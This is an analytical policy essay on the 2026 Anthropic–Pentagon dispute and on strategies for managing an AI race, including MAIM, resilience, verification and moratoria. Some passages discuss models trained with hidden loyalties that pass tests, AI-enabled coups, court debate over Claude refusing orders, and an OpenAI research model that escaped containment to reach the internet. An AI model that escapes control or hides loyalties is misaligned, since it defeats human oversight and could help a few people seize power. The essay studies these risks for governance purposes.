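On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it to only about 50 partners. The Pentagon had just imposed a ban that kept it from using the model, which might be the most powerful cyberweapon yet. "Panic set in," a former official recalled in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

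The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted Mythos for both spying on foreign communications and helping to protect military networks. Its senior officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the model. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A former official said that stopping its use would have been "unilateral disarmament". The NSA therefore kept access on an "experimental" basis, although the Pentagon no longer allowed Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, so the NSA may have needed the company's staff as well as its model.

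The government then interrupted the supply itself. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and its public counterpart Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and some of the engineers who had built the models. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the disruption also affected the NSA. The department let Anthropic restore access for selected organisations a few days before lifting the controls on 30 June.

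In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September. A month later it told them to "stand by". The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes the confusion to Hegseth's wish to punish Anthropic without weakening the military. The Air Force also warned in the second message that the instructions might change again depending on the litigation, so the reversal doesn't prove that contractors needed Claude. A Pentagon official called the reversal temporary and said the department-wide ban was still absolute.

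### Two courts and the present position

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the order to contractors. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The company therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two limits after delivering a model.

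On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as covering a supplier that poses a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also cited instances of Claude refusing requests. In one, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had since worked with the agency to fix the problem.

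The two courts applied different laws, so both could be right about the designations. They disagree more directly about the government's motive. The appeals court attributed the designation to failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public criticism.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and no decision had been reported by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

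The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). But when Michael was asked in a CNBC interview on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His answer does not rule out that the NSA's exception continues.

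Civilian agencies are moving closer to Anthropic, which the Pentagon has blacklisted. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that Anthropic agreed on 27 October to give federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount, and that the company says about 500 of them use Claude.

### Who should decide?

The government argues that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Hegseth told Amodei that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles. He also had practical worries. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, which could be disastrous during an attack. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology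 creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It based its limits on what it knew about how its models fail, and it also claimed the right not to sell its work for uses it considered wrong. The comparison with Raytheon is weaker than it sounds, because a missile does one job that the buyer can test, while a general-purpose model may be used for tasks that neither the developer nor the buyer has thought of.

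Anthropic has the better argument about the limit on weapons, and the Pentagon has the better argument about the limit on surveillance. Anthropic has real expertise on whether its model is reliable enough to control a weapon, though the Pentagon tests models too and should not have to take the company's word. Knowing how Claude works gives Anthropic no special authority on how much surveillance Americans should accept. But where the law sets no limit, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves that choice to the officials who want to use the tool, not to voters. Congress could write both limits into law so that the public would not have to trust either the company or the Pentagon to set them.

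### Where a supplier's leverage comes from

A supplier has leverage when the state would lose a lot by walking away. The loss depends on how much better the supplier's product is than the next best one, and on how long rivals need to catch up. Suppose a model is worth 100 a month to an agency, the best alternative is worth 80, and the gap stays the same for six months until rivals close it. By leaving now, the agency loses 120, plus the trouble of switching. If the alternative is worth only 10, it loses 540 plus the same trouble, and should accept much more demanding terms to stay.

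Claude and Mythos roughly fit these two cases. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified networks. Officials later said almost all the military systems that had run the government version of Claude had switched to other frontier models. One Google model was in use four days after its commercial release. Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend so heavily on one company. Mythos was harder to replace, and the NSA got an exception to the ban within months.

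Washington had several ways to push back, some much stronger than others. Cancelling the contract was a weak threat because it was worth $200 million over two years, and each year's share was about 0.2% of the $47 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in May. Frightening Anthropic's other customers was more effective, and the company told the courts that the designation had cost it billions in lost business.

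The export order was the most powerful, taking two of the company's best models off the market for more than two weeks. *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, a post on the EA Forum, describes this as the first use of export controls on an AI model. It objects that the order was triggered by a narrow way around the safeguards that also worked on other companies' models. The government can also help or hinder a company's access to computing power. A company that had fallen out with the president might not get the kind of legal help that the Mississippi data centres received.

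A race makes a government less willing to carry out most of these threats, because if it believes a lead of a few months could decide the balance of power, it will hesitate to cripple the company that holds that lead. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, complained that the government had loosened export controls on China and then used them "to blast an American company". But the same belief also gives the government a reason to seize the technology, which is roughly what Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

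So far the state has been more powerful than the company. Anthropic won an exception for one product but could not make the Pentagon accept its terms, and it needed official permission to switch its own models back on. A months-long lead in AI did not let a company overrule a government that had courts, police and other suppliers. The case is much weaker evidence about a company whose AI could disable those police or plan better than that government, or whose rivals were years behind.

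### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

A coup usually needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. A leader who had replaced soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him would not face this obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors therefore worry more about many ordinary decisions to automate government work than about one spectacular weapon.

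The loyalty might also be hidden. The head of an AI company could train a model to behave normally in every test but obey him in a crisis. If the military then put the model into its robots, he would secretly command part of the army. AI that helps to design its successors could pass the loyalty on. If the hidden behaviour appears in only one situation in a million, 100,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so changing suppliers does not solve the problem.

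A few people could also gain power simply by having exclusive access to the best AI. They might use it for months to plan strategy, hack, persuade people or design weapons while everyone else had much weaker systems. Nothing suggests that anyone has yet used an unreleased model to prepare a coup.

Under the proposed safeguards against these routes, companies would make and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, have their models audited for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups so that no faction had sole use of them. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI and oversee the leading companies more closely. They would also buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model would affect only part of the armed forces.

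Anthropic's dispute shows how hard the first of these safeguards could be to keep. A model that refuses to help with a coup has to be able to refuse orders, and the appeals court treated past refusals as evidence that Claude was a security risk. The Pentagon has a fair point that a model might refuse at the wrong moment. A model told to obey only lawful orders would also have to recognise which orders are lawful, and even two federal courts disagreed on whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic. Someone staging a coup would probably claim to be acting legally, and if they controlled the model's weights, they could try to train it to stop refusing.

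Giving more groups access to the best systems also creates more opportunities for theft or misuse. Audits take time, and a government in a race may be unwilling to wait for them.

A coup of this kind is probably not possible today, because armed forces adopt technology slowly, robots still need people to maintain and supply them, and a data centre's staff could cut its power. These obstacles become weaker as AI takes over more of those jobs, and rules against such a coup would be easier to pass while nobody is in a position to benefit from breaking them. Buying from several suppliers seems worth doing even if the risk of a coup is low, since it also protects against ordinary failures and high prices.

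### Could a democracy be trusted with dominance?

Supporters of Amodei's coalition proposal can accept much of this and still prefer that democracies win. Someone may gain a decisive advantage, and a government that faces elections, judges and a free press is less likely to abuse its power than one that does not. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. A dominant power could also end the race and enforce safety rules on everyone, which no treaty has yet done.

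This is a reasonable argument for preferring a democratic winner to an autocratic one, but a weaker argument for creating a winner at all. Truman may have shown restraint partly because he had few bombs. A decisive advantage would remove that outside check and leave only domestic ones. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote in its elections.

Dominance would also outlast the government that won it. If each new four-year term carried an independent 5% risk of a leader willing and able to turn the advantage against opponents, the chance of at least one such leader over ten terms would be about 40%. The 5% is only an illustration, but even a small risk per term adds up if the advantage is permanent and the harm might be too.

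The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. According to Judge Lin, a democratic government tried to make an example of a company for criticising it, and a court stopped part of the attempt. She first blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order, and issued her final ruling five months later. That is quick for a court but might be too slow if AI let a leader entrench himself in weeks.

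A coalition would be safer if several members had to agree before anyone could use the decisive systems. Those members would need physical control of some of the computers or models, because promised access can be withdrawn overnight. The June export order, for example, applied to every foreign national, including citizens of America's closest allies. A rival outside the coalition would still have to trust that its intentions were good, so even a trustworthy coalition could provoke a preventive attack.

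### Can the winner control its own AI?

All of this assumes that the AI does what its owners want. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

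A leading developer had therefore failed to contain one of its models, despite strong reasons to do so. It also noticed and stopped in the middle of a race, which some of the formal models would not predict. But the pause lasted only 11 days, about 6% of the six-month lead over China that many US officials believe the US has. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner imagined would use up that lead. A halt order also works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and it cannot recall a copy that has already left the company's computers.

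## Proposals to keep the race from ending in war: sabotage, resilience and agreement

An AI that escaped its makers' control would endanger other countries too, and an AI that stayed under control might be used by its makers against those countries. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop another country's AI project while they still can. The fifth claim in the argument for racing is that rivals could not or would not stop it by force. Many strategists think this claim may be false, but they disagree about whether to organise the threat of sabotage, make an attack pointless, or negotiate an agreement that would remove the reason to attack.

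### When a rival might attack an AI project

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an AI race leads to war only if leaders have a motive to use force and deterrence fails, meaning that they decide an attack is worth the likely losses. The motive is strongest when leaders believe a competitor is about to pull far ahead, and a mistaken belief could be enough to create it. Mueller also cites a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on a less obvious danger, that a country which already had AGI might attack others to preserve its lead.

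China might be content to let the United States develop more capable AI first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China copies American advances and tries to make better use of them. China would then have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to bomb them. Russia may have more reason to attack, since it has little hope of competing in AI by other means.

Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a race in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage or force to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that China would attack and Washington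 would back down, and a 17% chance that China would attack and Washington would not. These are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, but they don't support much confidence in the fifth claim.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under their 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power would threaten to disable any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance. The sabotage might begin with covert interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If every government expected this response, none should find a bid for dominance worthwhile. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the great powers are already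 close to this situation, and they want governments to make it more stable.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur would not need forces that could survive a first strike or have to admit responsibility.

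David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. A government considering MAIM would have to know whether it could see a rival's project, when to act against it, whether it could stop the project, and whether it could do so without starting a larger war.

### Seeing the project and drawing a line

Dangerous AI development may be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a country might hide AI development by spreading it across many sites or putting it underground, and that even an open data centre reveals little about how dangerous its models are. Abecassis adds that developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and can make it considerably more capable after the main training ends.

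Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are hard to bury because they give off so much heat, and that security at most laboratories is so lax that a well-funded spy agency could learn what they are doing. The first point is convincing for now, since Epoch AI was able to estimate the capacity of China's Horinger site from its cooling equipment. The second may not remain true, because a government that feared sabotage would tighten security.

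False alarms may be a bigger problem than missed ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that spies detect 90% of real attempts but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the months without one. Only about 15% of the alarms would be real. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND critique of MAIM by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), warns that such anxious mutual surveillance could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

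Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to obtain them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because a government cannot convincingly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it needs inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it. The government could threaten something else until the rival let inspectors in, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

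The proposed line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research with no human involvement. AI companies are approaching this gradually, as Anthropic's estimates of Claude's share of its research suggest. A country could keep moving towards full automation in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Abecassis also thinks the line comes dangerously late, because a recursion might move too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months or years.

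They also argue that a threat can deter even if its threshold is vague. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. But everyone would know if the grid went down, whereas with AI the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened at all.

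### Stopping the project without starting a war

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. AI chips would be harder to destroy this way because they vary in type and ownership. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both down but stops neither. Missiles would do more damage, but in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

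A delay might be enough for a rival that is close behind. If China trailed by six months and kept working, a six-month delay to the American project would let it catch up. The same delay would help Russia much less. China might also close the gap without destroying anything, by stealing the finished model. Delaney adds that a saboteur could plant malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so. The victim might then be afraid to use its own model for military work.

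The RAND critics object that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop, since it loses the project whether it abandons it or a rival destroys it. Suppose, for example, that winning is worth 100, the project costs 10, and sabotage works 80% of the time. The project is still worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average, so the country goes ahead. To deter it, sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time, or more than 99% if winning were worth 1,000.

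The saboteur could instead add a punishment. If each failed attempt also brought a loss of 15, the project's average value would fall to 20 − 10 − 12 = −2, and the country would do better to stay out. Strategists call the first approach deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. For this reason, Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment, which would make it much more dangerous.

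The victim of sabotage can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think gradual escalation would reduce this danger, since small acts of sabotage would show how seriously a rival took the matter and leave time to negotiate. That could work, but Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, and Washington might assume that the early steps were another empty warning.

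Hendrycks and Khoja also argue more broadly that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. If states would be tempted to attack anyway, it is better that they discuss limits beforehand. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it only made a determined rival slower and more cautious. These arguments are a good reason to talk about red lines but a weaker reason to make sabotage official policy, because a state that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to hold back when its intelligence is doubtful.

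### Making an attack pointless

MAIM works best if AI projects stay vulnerable, so its proponents warn against hardening them in ways that would alarm rivals. RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals field. The strategy is meant to get the country through the transition without a disaster, however fast AI advances, and to leave its leaders with as many options as possible. It does not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

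Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each improves its intelligence gathering and invests enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Each would also protect its infrastructure, strengthen its cybersecurity and prepare its people to cope with disruption. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace rested on each side knowing that the other could retaliate after any attack, and a standing threat to strike first would have undermined it.

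Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its practical use. No country would then gain total dominance in a single moment, and governments would mostly face a growing series of smaller threats, such as AI-assisted terrorism. If he is right, a country might even gain by coming second. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the long-term winner will be the country whose benefits from AI most exceed the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handled these problems well could overtake one that reached advanced AI first.

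The weakness is that nobody knows whether progress will stay gradual. In the earlier example of a fivefold research speedup, a six-month lead grew within a year to a gap of several years' normal progress, which might lead a state to break a promise not to attack. A leader's promise not to abuse its power would be even less reassuring. Delaney mentions one possible safeguard, building a refusal to overthrow foreign governments into the AI itself, but he doubts that Washington would accept this limit.

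Resilience is also expensive. Mueller notes that a government pays most of the cost in advance, and that an attacker can choose to strike whatever is left unprotected. Resilience can look threatening too, because burying a data centre makes it harder to bomb whether its owner is cautious or seeking dominance. Governments could reduce this problem by starting with measures that protect the country and its nuclear deterrent. Dispersing missile launchers and fixing software flaws, for example, make a state harder to dominate without helping it dominate others.

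### Would faster progress be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open race would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars by simulating crises and showing leaders how a rival might interpret their actions. Governments could run their own systems but agree on how to test them, making their forecasts easier to compare.

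Much of this depends on Kreps's assumption that governments and competing companies can see test results and the scale of training. But the race is moving quickly, and companies are keeping some of their best models secret. Kreps acknowledges that a country that revealed its progress could suffer if its rival did not, and that AI advice could reinforce leaders' mistakes. The escalation in Payne's simulated crises is another reason not to count on AI to keep the peace.

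Shortening a dangerous period reduces the total risk of war only if the yearly risk does not rise too much. For example, two years with a 6% risk of war each year carry a total risk of about 12%, compared with about 10% for ten years at 1%.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers speed the problem. He notes in the same collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. The time for outside testing before a release had shrunk from many months in some cases to days or weeks. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote in 2025 looks closer to his forecast, which leaves less time to build the openness that her argument depends on.

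### Standards and verification

Brundage wants governments to agree on minimum standards before a crisis forces them to. He thinks they share an interest in keeping people in control of AI, protecting the best models from theft, and preventing AI from helping anyone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of its AI. But a shared interest doesn't prevent cheating, as the Soviet Union showed when it violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

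Inspectors could start with computing power. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can estimate roughly how much compute a country has. They cannot easily tell what the chips are used for, and it is also hard to tell who controls a site, since a company may rent chips abroad.

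Brundage suggests that inspectors could account for how a country uses its chips. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could compare a site's maximum output with records of the work it did. He calls the unexplained remainder "dark compute". If a country had 100,000 chips and inspectors could account for 95% of their capacity, the remainder would equal 5,000 chips running full time. Whether that is acceptable depends on what 5,000 chips can do, which will keep changing as algorithms improve. Special hardware might confirm that a model has stayed within agreed limits without revealing secret details about it, but researchers still have to make such methods reliable.

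Verification could also make deterrence safer by reducing false alarms. In the earlier example, if inspections cut false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of ordinary months, about 65% of alarms would be real instead of 15%. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push governments to accept inspections, which could then replace most of the spying.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more doubtful about inspecting AI. Military and civilian systems are often nearly identical, so an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn valuable secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, perhaps with distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to avoid losing access to profitable markets. But militaries benefit from using ordinary commercial models, as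 the Pentagon and the PLA already do. A distinguishing mark is also useful only if cheats can't leave it off.

An agreement also needs penalties. The penalties Brundage proposes range from losing access to new chips, through trade sanctions and remotely disabling hardware, to military action by a coalition in extreme cases. He distinguishes such military action from a preventive attack because the target would have broken a rule known in advance. The distinction matters, but a country that never accepted the rule might not recognize it.

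### Calls for a moratorium

Some people want governments to stop frontier AI development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued for an international moratorium in *Time*. He wrote that the countries taking part should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", so a moratorium might still lead to the use of force.

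Abecassis would restrict the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres long before AI could automate its own development. This could make violations easier to detect, because inspectors can count factories and large sites more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. It would also leave more time to respond to a violation. But everyone would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits, and leaders would have to threaten force over a factory or data centre whose danger was still theoretical, which their own citizens might not support.

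An agreement based on chips may also not last, because Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A moratorium could still allow time for safety research, but governments would need to use that time well. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if larger agreements fail. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

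### What governments have agreed so far

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Brundage cites this agreement, along with a US-sponsored declaration on the responsible military use of AI, as an early step towards keeping human judgement in decisions about force. The agreement addresses one of the worst possible uses of AI, but it would be very hard to verify because an inspector would have to examine the software of a nuclear command system, which no government is likely to permit. It also does not limit how capable either country's AI can become.

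The "joint guardrails" that President Trump said he and Xi had agreed on in November 2026 could mean anything from a telephone line to limits on training. Only limits that a worried government could verify would do much to reassure it. Brundage points out that the United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them the need for it. Arms-control agreements with serious verification took years to prepare, and governments may not have that long to prepare one for AI.

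### What each strategy assumes about detection and trust

| Strategy | What governments must be able to detect | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage (MAIM) | A bid for dominance, early enough to stop it | That a rival will attack only over a real bid, and that its victim will keep any response limited |
| Resilience (AGI Rideout) | New threats, early enough to prepare defences | Mainly their own defences |
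| Restraint and reassurance (Mazarr) | Whether a rival is pulling far ahead | A rival's promise not to attack, and a leader's promise not to abuse its lead |
| Faster, more open progress (Kreps) | Rivals' test results and scale of training | That rivals are not hiding their best models |
| Standards with inspections (Brundage) | Where the chips are and how their owners use them | Inspectors, and other members' willingness to punish cheating |
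| A moratorium based on chips | Chip factories and large data centres | That nobody can get far with hidden or ordinary hardware |

A government that distrusts its rivals can begin with resilience, which it can build without anyone's permission. Resilience would give it time if AI advances gradually, but might not be enough if one country suddenly pulls away. MAIM is designed for that situation, but governments would then have the least time to check whether an alarm was real. An agreement would require less trust if inspections worked well. Delaney therefore recommends investing in verification research now, whichever strategy a government prefers, so that inspection methods exist if it later wants a deal.
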